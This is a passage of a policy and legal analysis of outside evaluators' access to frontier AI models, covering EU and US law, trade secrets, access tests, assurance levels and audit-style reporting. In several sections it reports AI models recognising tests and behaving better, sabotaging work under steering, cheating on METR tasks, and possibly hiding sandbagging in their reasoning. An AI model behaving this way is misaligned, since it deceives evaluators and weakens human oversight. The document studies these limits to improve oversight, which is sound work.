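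One reason to switch logs off is that the developer can read the test questions in them, and those questions may then end up in its training data, even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* cites a study that found strong signs of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models. A developer under investigation could also learn from the logs what the Commission suspects, long before receiving any formal findings.

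CCIA Europe is right about the security value of logs, but its legal argument is weaker. Article 55 requires "adequate" protection, which a developer might still provide with one set of logs turned off if the Commission's experts worked in an isolated environment. The Commission could hardly fine a company for obeying the Commission's own order. But if no other safeguard replaced the logs, the order would conflict with Article 55, and the Act would prevail.

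To notice someone copying the weights, a developer needs to know which account connected, when, and how much data it took. These records are mostly separate from the prompts and answers, which the Commission needs to hide to keep a test secret.

| Arrangement | What the developer sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer keeps everything and promises not to study it** | The whole test | The Commission cannot easily check the promise |
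| **Developer keeps connection records only** | Account, time and amount of data | Misses harmful use that involves little data |
| **Commission keeps the transcripts** | Connection records | The Commission guards the evidence about its own experts |
| **Third party keeps the transcripts** | Connection records, plus relevant transcripts after an agreed event | One more organisation to trust and to protect from hackers |

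The last arrangement looks best for a model without safeguards. The custodian could release the relevant passages if the connection records showed signs of theft or an outside organisation reported an attack. Each entry in the log could include a fingerprint of the one before, so nobody could delete a line unnoticed. Tlaie and Farrell propose using a blockchain for such records, but a custodian independent of both sides could use something simpler.

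A custodian who only stores transcripts cannot stop an attack in progress, so the evaluator would still have to monitor the model live. The Commission can set these terms in its access decision. If a custodian would keep the test secret, a developer could fairly argue that switching off all logging is not "necessary".

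## Trade secrets, confidentiality and constitutional limits

Even if an evaluator can keep the weights safe, a developer may object that weights, training methods and test results are trade secrets. That objection rarely defeats a legal duty to show them to a regulator, because information remains a trade secret when the recipient must keep it confidential. Disputes are usually over who else will see the information and what they may do with it.

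### What counts as a trade secret

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors don't know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Unpublished weights fit this definition well, and developers have few other ways to protect them. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) explains that US copyright requires a human author, whereas weights come from a mathematical process. Patents do not cover abstract ideas, such as a description of a new model architecture. Much progress in AI comes from better data and know-how, which companies can usually protect only through secrecy.

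The more specific a training method is, the easier it is to claim as a trade secret. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, gives the example of a developer with a new rule for filtering its data. The rule may be a trade secret, but the developer can say that it filters its data without revealing the rule.

Test results are harder to classify. A record of which training methods reduced lying, and which failed, could save a rival months of work. But a score showing that a model can help someone make a nerve agent may do little more than embarrass the developer, which does not by itself make the information commercially valuable.

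The EU's Trade Secrets Directive does not affect rules that require companies to give information to the public or the authorities in the public interest. It also treats acquiring a trade secret as lawful where EU or national law requires or allows it. A developer therefore cannot rely on the Directive to refuse access under Article 92 of the AI Act.

Margoni and King (2026) describe the transparency duties in Article 53 of the Act as tiered. Authorities can obtain the full technical documentation, companies that build on the model receive less, and the public gets a summary of the training content.

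### Secrecy duties in the EU

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only "strictly necessary" data, and must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it. The article does not let a developer refuse a request merely because the answer contains a secret. If the Commission asks for weights, the argument will therefore be about whether less intrusive access would be enough.

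Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that the article favours companies, because "strictly necessary" is a high, undefined threshold and a company can often obstruct access just by asserting confidentiality. The threshold is undefined, but it limits what authorities may request and is not a condition for disclosure, as the post presents it. The post also quotes a clause about not hindering enforcement, which does not appear in the adopted article.

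The European Commission's July 2026 regulation partly addresses the complaint about unsupported claims of secrecy. In proceedings that may lead to a fine, Article 9 lets the Commission require a company to justify its secrecy claims for each document and describe every redaction. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids EU officials from disclosing professional secrets, including information about companies, even after they leave their posts. The regulation extends this duty to the independent experts who evaluate models. It sets no fine for an expert who leaks a secret, but a developer could sue under national trade secret law, which covers using a secret in breach of a duty as well as disclosing it. An expert could probably reuse general testing skills learned at one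 company, but not that company's training recipe.

Article 78 also allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to keep it confidential, where sharing is necessary and consistent with international agreements. The Commission would struggle to show that sharing a copy of the weights was necessary, but it might find sharing test results easier to justify.

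### Who may read the Commission's file

After the Commission sends a developer its preliminary findings, the developer can ask to see the file so it can defend itself. The file may contain other companies' secrets, for example if the Commission compared the developer's filters with a rival's.

Article 8 of the regulation therefore provides two levels of access. The developer receives every document mentioned in the findings, with secrets redacted. A limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the whole unredacted file, in some cases only at the Commission's premises. They may not pass the contents to the developer or use them for anything except the case and related proceedings. Any of them who joins the developer or a competitor during the investigation or within three years of its end must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer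 have access to the documents. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from these outsiders.

The file that the developer can see excludes the Commission's internal documents, and the regulation doesn't specify whether an evaluator's report counts as one. The developer should receive the report if the preliminary findings mention it. The Commission could redact the test questions for the developer's staff but let the developer's outside experts read them. The developer could then challenge the test without being able to train its next model on the questions.

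CCIA Europe objected that the March draft gave third parties too much access to the file and the Commission too much discretion over redactions. The final text lets only named outsiders see unredacted documents, which largely meets the first objection. The Commission still decides what is secret, but if companies decided, they could hide evidence that a rival needs for its defence.

The association also wanted the Commission to be able to extend the one-week period for objecting to a disclosure. The final regulation keeps the one-week period, and its general rule on extensions covers only time limits that the Commission sets. However, if a company objects, the Commission must adopt a reasoned decision before disclosing the documents, and must wait at least another week after notifying the company. A company with hundreds of disputed documents could briefly object to the disclosure of all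 of them, then use the second week to ask a court to suspend the decision.

CCIA Europe also worried about one expert evaluating several competing developers. The expert might leak secrets, and giving every company the same advice might create the same security weakness at all of them. The final text does not forbid sharing experts in this way. A ban would make evaluations harder to staff while qualified evaluators are scarce, and it would make models harder to compare. Assigning separate staff to rival companies would reduce the risk of leaks, and occasionally using a second team could catch weaknesses in the first team's advice.

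### American law on a demand for weights

No court appears to have decided whether the US Constitution limits a demand that a developer show its weights to an evaluator. The relevant laws affect government evaluators and private auditors differently.

| | Government evaluator | Private auditor required by statute |
|---|---|---|
| **Trade Secrets Act** | A federal employee who leaks the weights without legal authority commits a crime | Usually does not apply; the developer relies on its contract and ordinary trade secret law |
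| **Takings Clause** | Weak claim if the weights stay secret; stronger if officials publish them or use them to help a rival | Similar, but the developer may also object to having an outsider on its premises |
| **Fourth Amendment** | The government generally needs consent, a warrant or a chance for the developer to seek review first | Applies only if the auditor is in effect acting for the government |

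Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who leaks a trade secret loses their job and can be fined or imprisoned for up to a year. The Act does not give a company the right to withhold information from the government.

Companies also worry that rivals or journalists could obtain their secrets through the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The July text of the U.S. House's FRONTIER Act exempts licensed verifiers' reports and supporting materials from FOIA. The exemption doesn't cover the unredacted copies of other reports that developers must send to the Under Secretary. For those, developers would rely on FOIA's existing exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

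### When disclosure amounts to a taking

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. The leading case on how the clause applies to trade secrets is the US Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984). Pesticide makers had to submit test data to the Environmental Protection Agency to register a product. The agency could disclose some of the data and consider it when reviewing a competitor's application.

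In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984), as reported by Environmental Law Reporter, the Supreme Court first ruled that trade secrets are property under the Takings Clause if state law recognises them as such. Whether the EPA had taken that property then depended on what Monsanto could reasonably expect when it submitted the data.

| When Monsanto submitted its data | What the pesticide statute said | Result |
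|---|---|---|
| **Before 22 October 1972** | Nothing about the agency's use or disclosure of the data | No taking |
| **From then until 30 September 1978** | Promised secrecy for data marked as trade secrets | A taking if the agency broke the promise |
| **From 1 October 1978** | Allowed specified uses and disclosures | No taking |

For the last period, the US Supreme Court reasoned that submitting data under known conditions in exchange for a registration "can hardly be called a taking". Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing separately in the same case, stressed that using secrets inside an agency differs from disclosing them to the public.

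The distinction between studying a trade secret and disclosing it would help a government evaluator. If officials study weights on the developer's servers and don't share what they learn, the weights keep their commercial value. The developer would have a much better claim if officials published its training method or passed it to a competitor.

A law that destroys a trade secret's entire value could be a taking. Otherwise, a court weighs the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that forced tobacco companies to disclose their formulas. Musser calls it the only case in which a court struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets, and even there the two judges in the majority gave different reasons.

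A developer could argue that *Monsanto* doesn't cover its business. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special government benefit, and contrasted it with a licence to sell dangerous pesticides. No court has decided which of these a frontier model resembles more. The comparison with pesticides is stronger if the government licenses models because of their dangers, but weaker if the company uses a model only internally, since it then receives no permission to sell anything in return.

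Requiring AI companies to let auditors onto their premises could also be a taking of property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a rule letting union organisers onto farms was a taking, but said that health and safety inspections generally are not. An auditor who checks for catastrophic risks resembles a safety inspector, but no court has decided whether the exception covers a private auditor who works inside an AI company for months.

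Musser suggests that statutes should not promise secrecy for information that officials may later need to publish, and should provide for arbitration over compensation. The government should hardly ever need to publish weights, so it has little reason not to promise to keep them secret, and a firm promise would limit the developer's loss. The law could separately list the findings that officials may publish, so that developers know in advance what could become public.

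A pending case may clarify how specific a developer's trade secret claim has to be. xAI is challenging California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law during the lawsuit, criticising xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that xAI first had to show that the information qualified as a trade secret.

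*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the appeals court heard the case on 18 November but had not published a decision ten days later. *xAI v. Bonta* (Knight Institute, 2026) describes a brief supporting greater public transparency.

A developer resisting an evaluator could identify its weights as a trade secret more easily than xAI could with general summaries. But the developer would find it harder to prove a loss, because the evaluator would keep the weights confidential. Hattingh suggests that disclosure to regulators might serve some of the public interest behind California's law. If so, confidential access would be easier to defend than a duty to publish.

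### Inspections without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. Tests that a developer agrees to, such as CAISI's, generally don't raise a Fourth Amendment problem.

In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed police to inspect vehicle junkyards without a warrant because the industry was "closely regulated". Such inspections are allowed only if the government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry and inspecting without a warrant is necessary for the regulations to work. The law must also limit the time, place and scope of inspections closely enough to substitute for a warrant.

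In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down an ordinance requiring hotels to show guest records to police on demand. A hotel owner who refused could be arrested immediately, with no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand. The Court noted that it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and vehicle junkyards.

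No court has decided whether frontier AI belongs on that list. Developers can point out that detailed regulation of their industry has barely begun. The government can reply that the Court saw no clear and significant risk to public welfare in running a hotel, and that this is harder to say of models that could help make biological weapons.

Legislators can mostly avoid the constitutional question by letting a developer challenge a demand before penalties begin. Evaluators seldom need to surprise a company when they ask for weights, although they might if they suspect it is hiding a model. Sections 4 and 5 of the July FRONTIER text do not provide for such a challenge, and penalties of up to $1 million a day could build up while a developer contests the demand. The government could argue that only a court can impose those penalties. But *Patel* requires an opportunity for review before a company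 risks a penalty for refusing, so the bill would be safer if it paused penalties during a prompt challenge.

The Fourth Amendment normally doesn't apply to private auditors, but in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches because federal rules strongly encouraged the tests. A developer could rely on *Skinner* to challenge an audit if a statute required it to admit the auditor and the auditor reported to the government. No court has decided whether that reasoning applies to AI audits.

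### What evaluators may publish

Private evaluators usually sign a non-disclosure agreement, which defines what information is confidential, limits how they can use it and sets how long they must protect it. The developer may also review the evaluator's report before publication. A right to comment lets the developer correct mistakes, a right to redact lets it remove passages, and a veto lets it stop the report.

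Confidentiality terms can cancel much of the benefit of deep access. Suppose an evaluator reads a model's activations and finds that the model recognises 40 per cent of sabotage tests as tests. If the agreement makes all results confidential, the evaluator can tell only the developer. An evaluator with an ordinary account might publish a weaker finding that every customer can read.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the Hugging Face investigators' report, a far broader category than trade secrets. The FRONTIER Act would let developers redact a verifier's report only as far as reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, risk-prevention mechanisms, public safety, national security or privacy, and would require them to describe and justify each redaction. But protecting "risk-prevention mechanisms" could justify redacting the account of a filter that failed,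 which may be what the public most needs to know.

Under the bill, the Under Secretary could read the full report when reviewing a redaction, but the verifier could not ask for a review. The bill has no comparable procedure for redactions in compliance auditors' reports.

The Commission's appointed experts may not publish confidential findings on their own initiative, and the Commission does not have to publish the summaries that Uuk requested. Anyone can request documents under the EU's general access rules, but the Commission can withhold them to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

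Some laws protect people who report wrongdoing even if they signed a confidentiality agreement. US federal law shields individuals, including contractors, from trade secret liability if they confidentially report a suspected violation to an official or a lawyer. The EU Trade Secrets Directive protects people who disclose misconduct in the general public interest, and Article 78 of the AI Act preserves that exception. Neither the US nor the EU protection clearly covers someone who reports that a model has a dangerous ability if no law has been broken.

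The evaluator's contract with the developer should allow the evaluator to warn a regulator about a serious risk even if the developer has done nothing illegal. It should also guarantee the evaluator's right to publish its overall conclusion, the access it received, and how much the developer removed from the report and why. If the evaluator can't obtain those terms, shallower access with freedom to publish may inform the public better. Deep access under strict secrecy is still worth having when a regulator will read the full report and can act on it.

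## How much access is enough, and what follows when less is given

Developers and evaluators often agree that some access is due but disagree about how much. Laws, codes and proposals use four tests to decide: whether the access suits the evaluation's purpose, whether it is necessary, whether it matches what the developer's own testers had, and which level on a fixed scale fits the model's risk.

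### Four tests

| Test | Who decides | Who must prove what | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Whoever sets the aim of the evaluation | The evaluator connects each request to the aim | The developer narrows the aim, or the evaluator inflates it |
| **Necessity** | The party requesting access, subject to a regulator or court | The evaluator shows that less would not be enough | The developer offers a weak substitute that nobody has yet shown to fail |
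| **Parity** | Mostly the developer, through its own earlier choices | The developer shows that outsiders don't need a method its staff used, or offers an equivalent | The developer avoids a method or calls it research |
| **Fixed levels** | Whoever rates the risk, usually the developer | The developer justifies its rating | The developer calls a new model a minor update |

The European Commission's regulation uses a purpose test, requiring access "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". Developers like this approach too. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading developers, describes how its members arrange "fit-for-purpose" assessments by third parties "where appropriate". A purpose test is flexible, but it lets whoever sets the evaluation's objectives largely decide how much access evaluators get.

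Necessity is a stricter test, and how strict depends on the wording. The Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act use "reasonably necessary", which would probably let an evaluator get log-probabilities that save two weeks of sampling. Under "strictly necessary", the AI Act's phrase for data requests, a developer could reply that the sampling would also work. Evaluators may also need to see a model's activations before they can prove that the activations contain something its answers don't, so they usually have to rely on findings from other models, such as Anthropic's finding of unwritten test awareness in Mythos Preview.

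Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy post written with the auditing institute AVERI, proposes a parity rule. If a developer's internal evaluations relied on a kind of access, outside evaluators should get "functionally equivalent access" unless the developer demonstrates that the access is unnecessary, or that an alternative would let outsiders run equally good evaluations for loss of control. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which knows what methods it used and why.

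A parity rule gives outsiders little if the developer tests its own models badly. It could also discourage good testing, since a company that tries a revealing new method may then have to share it. A developer might also try to avoid sharing a method such as steering by saying that a separate research team used it, so it was not part of an "evaluation". A contract can prevent this by covering every method whose results the company used to decide whether to release the model.

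Parity also depends on which employees evaluators are compared with. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests employees who conduct similar risk assessments, or senior alignment researchers. The comparison with senior alignment researchers helps evaluators at a company where nobody does similar assessments.

Fixed levels make access predictable and shorten negotiations. But someone has to rate the risk before the evaluation meant to measure it. Charnock and colleagues let companies choose the level, and companies may choose different levels for model access, information and time. A developer could therefore advertise generous model access while giving evaluators very little time to use it.

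### AEF-1 and the assurance levels

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, it requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", so how much access is enough depends on the evaluation's purpose. It also recommends giving evaluators the model's standing instructions, information about training, internal test results and known vulnerabilities, where relevant. Evaluators should be able to fine-tune a model if its users can. To protect independence, payment must not depend on the results, and evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.

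An evaluator can cite AEF-1 when it turns down a poor offer, but outsiders can seldom check whether a project met the standard. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) compares evaluation projects with AEF-1, but it relies on observable signs of access because the contract terms were not public.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper led by Miles Brundage of AVERI, ties the access auditors need to how confident people need to be in an audit's conclusion. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and describes the access each level of confidence would require.

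| Level | Typical access and length | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1, limited** | API access to several versions, with chain of thought, logits and a switch for the filters; weeks to a few months | Standard tests found no reliable help with new cyberattacks | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
| **AAL-2, moderate** | Grey-box access, removal of all safeguards, records and interviews; months | The auditor reproduced the company's tests, and staff followed the release rules | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs |
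| **AAL-3, high** | White-box access to all models and authority to examine anything; years | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| **AAL-4, very high** | Continuous checks, tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | The company is complying, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways to cheat |

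The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Its very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1 and $1 million or more for AAL-2. The top two levels were not yet feasible as of January 2026, according to the paper.

These levels describe confidence and are easy to confuse with Charnock and colleagues' AL1 to AL3, which describe access. For example, AAL-1 includes logits, unlike AL1. The assurance levels have the advantage of defining what follows when an auditor gets less access than requested. An auditor who wanted AAL-2 but was refused interviews and internal records can still publish a conclusion at AAL-1.

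### One developer's offer under each test

Suppose a developer's new model scores far above its predecessor in biology and on long research tasks. The developer's staff used a helpful-only version to test whether it could help with biological weapons. When they used steering to suppress the model's recognition that it was being tested, it sabotaged its work more often. An outside laboratory wants to study both risks. The developer offers the laboratory ten business days of API access to the release version, with the filters on and only summaries of the model's reasoning.

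| Test | Helpful-only version | Steering | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Required for the biology question | Required for the sabotage question, unless another method can deal with test awareness | Enough to answer both questions |
| **Necessity** | Required, because refusals hide ability | Required only if a less intrusive method would fail | As many days as the laboratory can justify |
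| **Parity** | Required | Required, or an equivalent | Not clearly covered |
| **Fixed levels** | Required from AL1 upwards | Required at AL3 but not at AL2 | At least 20 business days at AL2, more at AL3 |

The developer has no good argument for withholding the helpful-only version, since it already exists and all four tests require it.

The tests differ on steering. Under a necessity test, the developer could offer the raw chain of thought and let the laboratory edit out any mention of being tested. The laboratory would reply that it cannot edit out awareness of the test that the model never writes down. It would probably win access to a steering switch, but might not get the activations themselves. Parity leads to the switch more directly, because the developer used steering and would have to show that outsiders don't need it.

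When access is set at fixed levels, how much is enough depends on the size of the jump in capability. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL2 for "significant capability jumps" and AL3 for "step-changes in capabilities", but give no measure for telling the two apart. The developer will prefer AL2, which doesn't include steering.

Only the fixed levels clearly rule out ten days of access. The parity rule covers "access modalities", so the developer could argue that it does not cover time, even if its own staff had three months. Under the purpose and necessity tests, the laboratory would have to produce a schedule showing how long it needs to design, run and analyse its tests.

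No single test gives the laboratory everything it needs, so a good contract could use parity for methods the developer has used and the purpose test for methods it has not, and set a fixed minimum amount of time. The purpose test would stop the developer from avoiding a demand for fine-tuning just because it had never tried fine-tuning.

### What the laboratory can still conclude

If the developer won't improve its offer, the laboratory can narrow its conclusion to how much help with biological weapons its staff got from the release version in ten days. It should give no opinion on what the model could do without safeguards, because it has not tested that.

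The sabotage tests are harder to interpret. Suppose the laboratory completes 1,200 runs and sees no sabotage. The usual rule of thumb, 3/*n*, puts the true rate below 0.25 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But if the model recognised a share *a* of the runs as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the others are informative, and the limit becomes:

3 ÷ [*n* × (1 − *a*)]

If *a* is 80 per cent, 240 informative runs remain and the limit rises to 1.25 per cent. If the laboratory sees only summaries of the model's reasoning, it can't estimate *a* well, so it can't give a reliable limit for real use. It should state this limitation next to the result, since a company could otherwise quote "no sabotage in 1,200 runs" without it.

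The developer should then allow a wider safety margin when deciding whether to release the model. According to the post by Apollo Research, the Code of Practice requires safety margins that account for an assessment's limitations. If the developer had decided it could accept a sabotage rate of up to 1 per cent, the first limit would support release and the second would not. A developer that withholds steering from outsiders should have to use the less favourable figure, unless it can justify a better one.

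OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what assessments increasingly need to disclose: the system tested, its tools and test software, the elicitation methods, the resources available and the checks on the results. Evaluators should also disclose what they asked for but did not get, because readers cannot tell from a list of methods whether the evaluator chose them or had no alternative.

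A sanction makes sense only if the developer had a duty to give the access. It would have that duty if the Commission demanded the same access under Article 92, and the Commission could fine a refusal. A licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act would have to report any material limit on its access, which would at least alert the regulator.

### The comparison with financial auditing

ISA 705, an international auditing standard, sets out how financial auditors report that they couldn't obtain enough evidence. If the possible errors are material but confined to part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which might accept the accounts except for the stock in one warehouse that nobody could count. If the possible errors are both material and pervasive, the auditor issues a disclaimer, which means giving no opinion.

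*Frontier AI Auditing* says that auditors should "make adverse inferences" if a company refuses access without adequate justification, citing ISA 705 and its American counterpart. This goes further than ISA 705, which requires evidence of serious errors for an adverse opinion. When evidence is missing, the auditor gives a qualified opinion or a disclaimer. AI evaluators should keep the same distinction. If a developer refuses to share its steering tool, evaluators have good reason to treat its claim about sabotage as unproven, but the refusal does not prove that the model would sabotage anything.

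The comparison fails in several ways:

- **Gaps are harder to contain.** An uncounted warehouse affects one part of the accounts. If a model recognises tests, every result about its behaviour may be wrong, so an evaluator who followed ISA 705 closely would often have to issue a disclaimer.
- **There is no settled standard to audit against.** *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on the protocols for external evaluations, their scope or how to disclose and act on their results. Evaluators also have no agreed measure of which errors are material.
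- **A disclaimer has fewer consequences.** The American securities regulator generally doesn't accept accounts on which the auditor has given no opinion. Most developers can release a model whatever an outside evaluator decides.
- **Other auditors start with more access.** *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of AI audits, notes that auditors in fields such as medical devices can get full access to the systems they audit. For them, a refusal is an exception that needs explaining.

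Evaluators can still borrow auditors' practice of limiting an opinion to match the evidence they lack. In the hypothetical case, the laboratory could give a qualified opinion on the public product's biological risk, excluding the model's underlying ability, and issue a disclaimer on sabotage, meaning that it gives no opinion.

### How evaluators have reported what they could not establish

METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 resembles a qualified opinion. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but said several supporting claims were weak without further analysis. It was concerned that evaluation awareness had weakened Anthropic's alignment tests. METR added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence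 was reasonable to use, but it is not available before a release.

In June 2026, METR reported on GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the answer depended on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| **Count it as failure** | 11.3 hours |
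| **Leave those attempts out** | 71 hours |
| **Count it as success** | More than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. More API access would not necessarily have made the measurements robust, because the problem came from METR's tasks and the model's behaviour. Evaluators should distinguish such limits from those the developer imposed, since only the latter reflect on the developer.

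METR also disclosed that OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR did not change its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Apollo Research reported a similar limit in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*. GPT-5 showed awareness that its alignment was being evaluated in 14 per cent of samples, and it reasoned about how its work would be graded in 48 per cent. Apollo Research therefore could not rule out that the model behaved better in the tests than it would in use.

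For its review of four companies' internal models, METR used wording closer to an auditor's. Its report opens with a statement that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR could "qualify" this statement if a company removed something important. But METR decided what counted as important, and it removed some supporting details without qualifying the statement.

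### What a developer's written assurances can support

Developers sometimes answer written questions instead of giving access. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" for GPT-5, and OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence that its results were not misleading.

METR published a summary of such assurances when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. OpenAI stated, among other things, that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them, and its conclusion that the model was a low-risk improvement on GPT-5 partly depended on them.

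One of METR's own checks also depended on OpenAI's assurances. METR read the model's reasoning for signs of sandbagging and found none, although it called its evidence weak. If OpenAI had trained the model to hide such reasoning, finding none would have meant much less. An assurance can therefore affect how far an evaluator should trust its own observations.

A developer's assurances are most useful for facts it certainly knows, such as whether it trained a model on its chain of thought. They can support the conclusion that the risk is low if the stated facts are true. A statement that the developer knows of no contrary evidence is much weaker, because a developer that never looked for sandbagging could honestly make it. In the invented case, the developer could not honestly say this about sabotage, since its own steering tests found some. The laboratory would therefore learn more by asking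 specifically about those tests than by asking for general reassurance.

Outside reviewers can also examine a developer's methods and evidence without running the tests themselves. OpenAI took this approach for some large worst-case experiments because few organisations outside the major laboratories had the equipment and expertise to run them. Such a review can support the conclusion that the experiment was well designed, and may uncover mistakes in the analysis. It can't show that the developer reported every run unless the reviewers also have the complete records.

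Financial auditors also rely on written statements from managers, but under another international standard, ISA 580, these are not enough evidence on their own. If managers will not confirm in writing that they have given the auditor all relevant information, the auditor must decline to give an opinion. AI evaluators could adopt the same rule for internal test results. They should also ask that a named executive sign the statement, that the developer correct it if the facts change, and that the evaluator be allowed to publish it. A false public statement about catastrophic risk could then expose the developer to a penalty in California or, from January 2027, New York.
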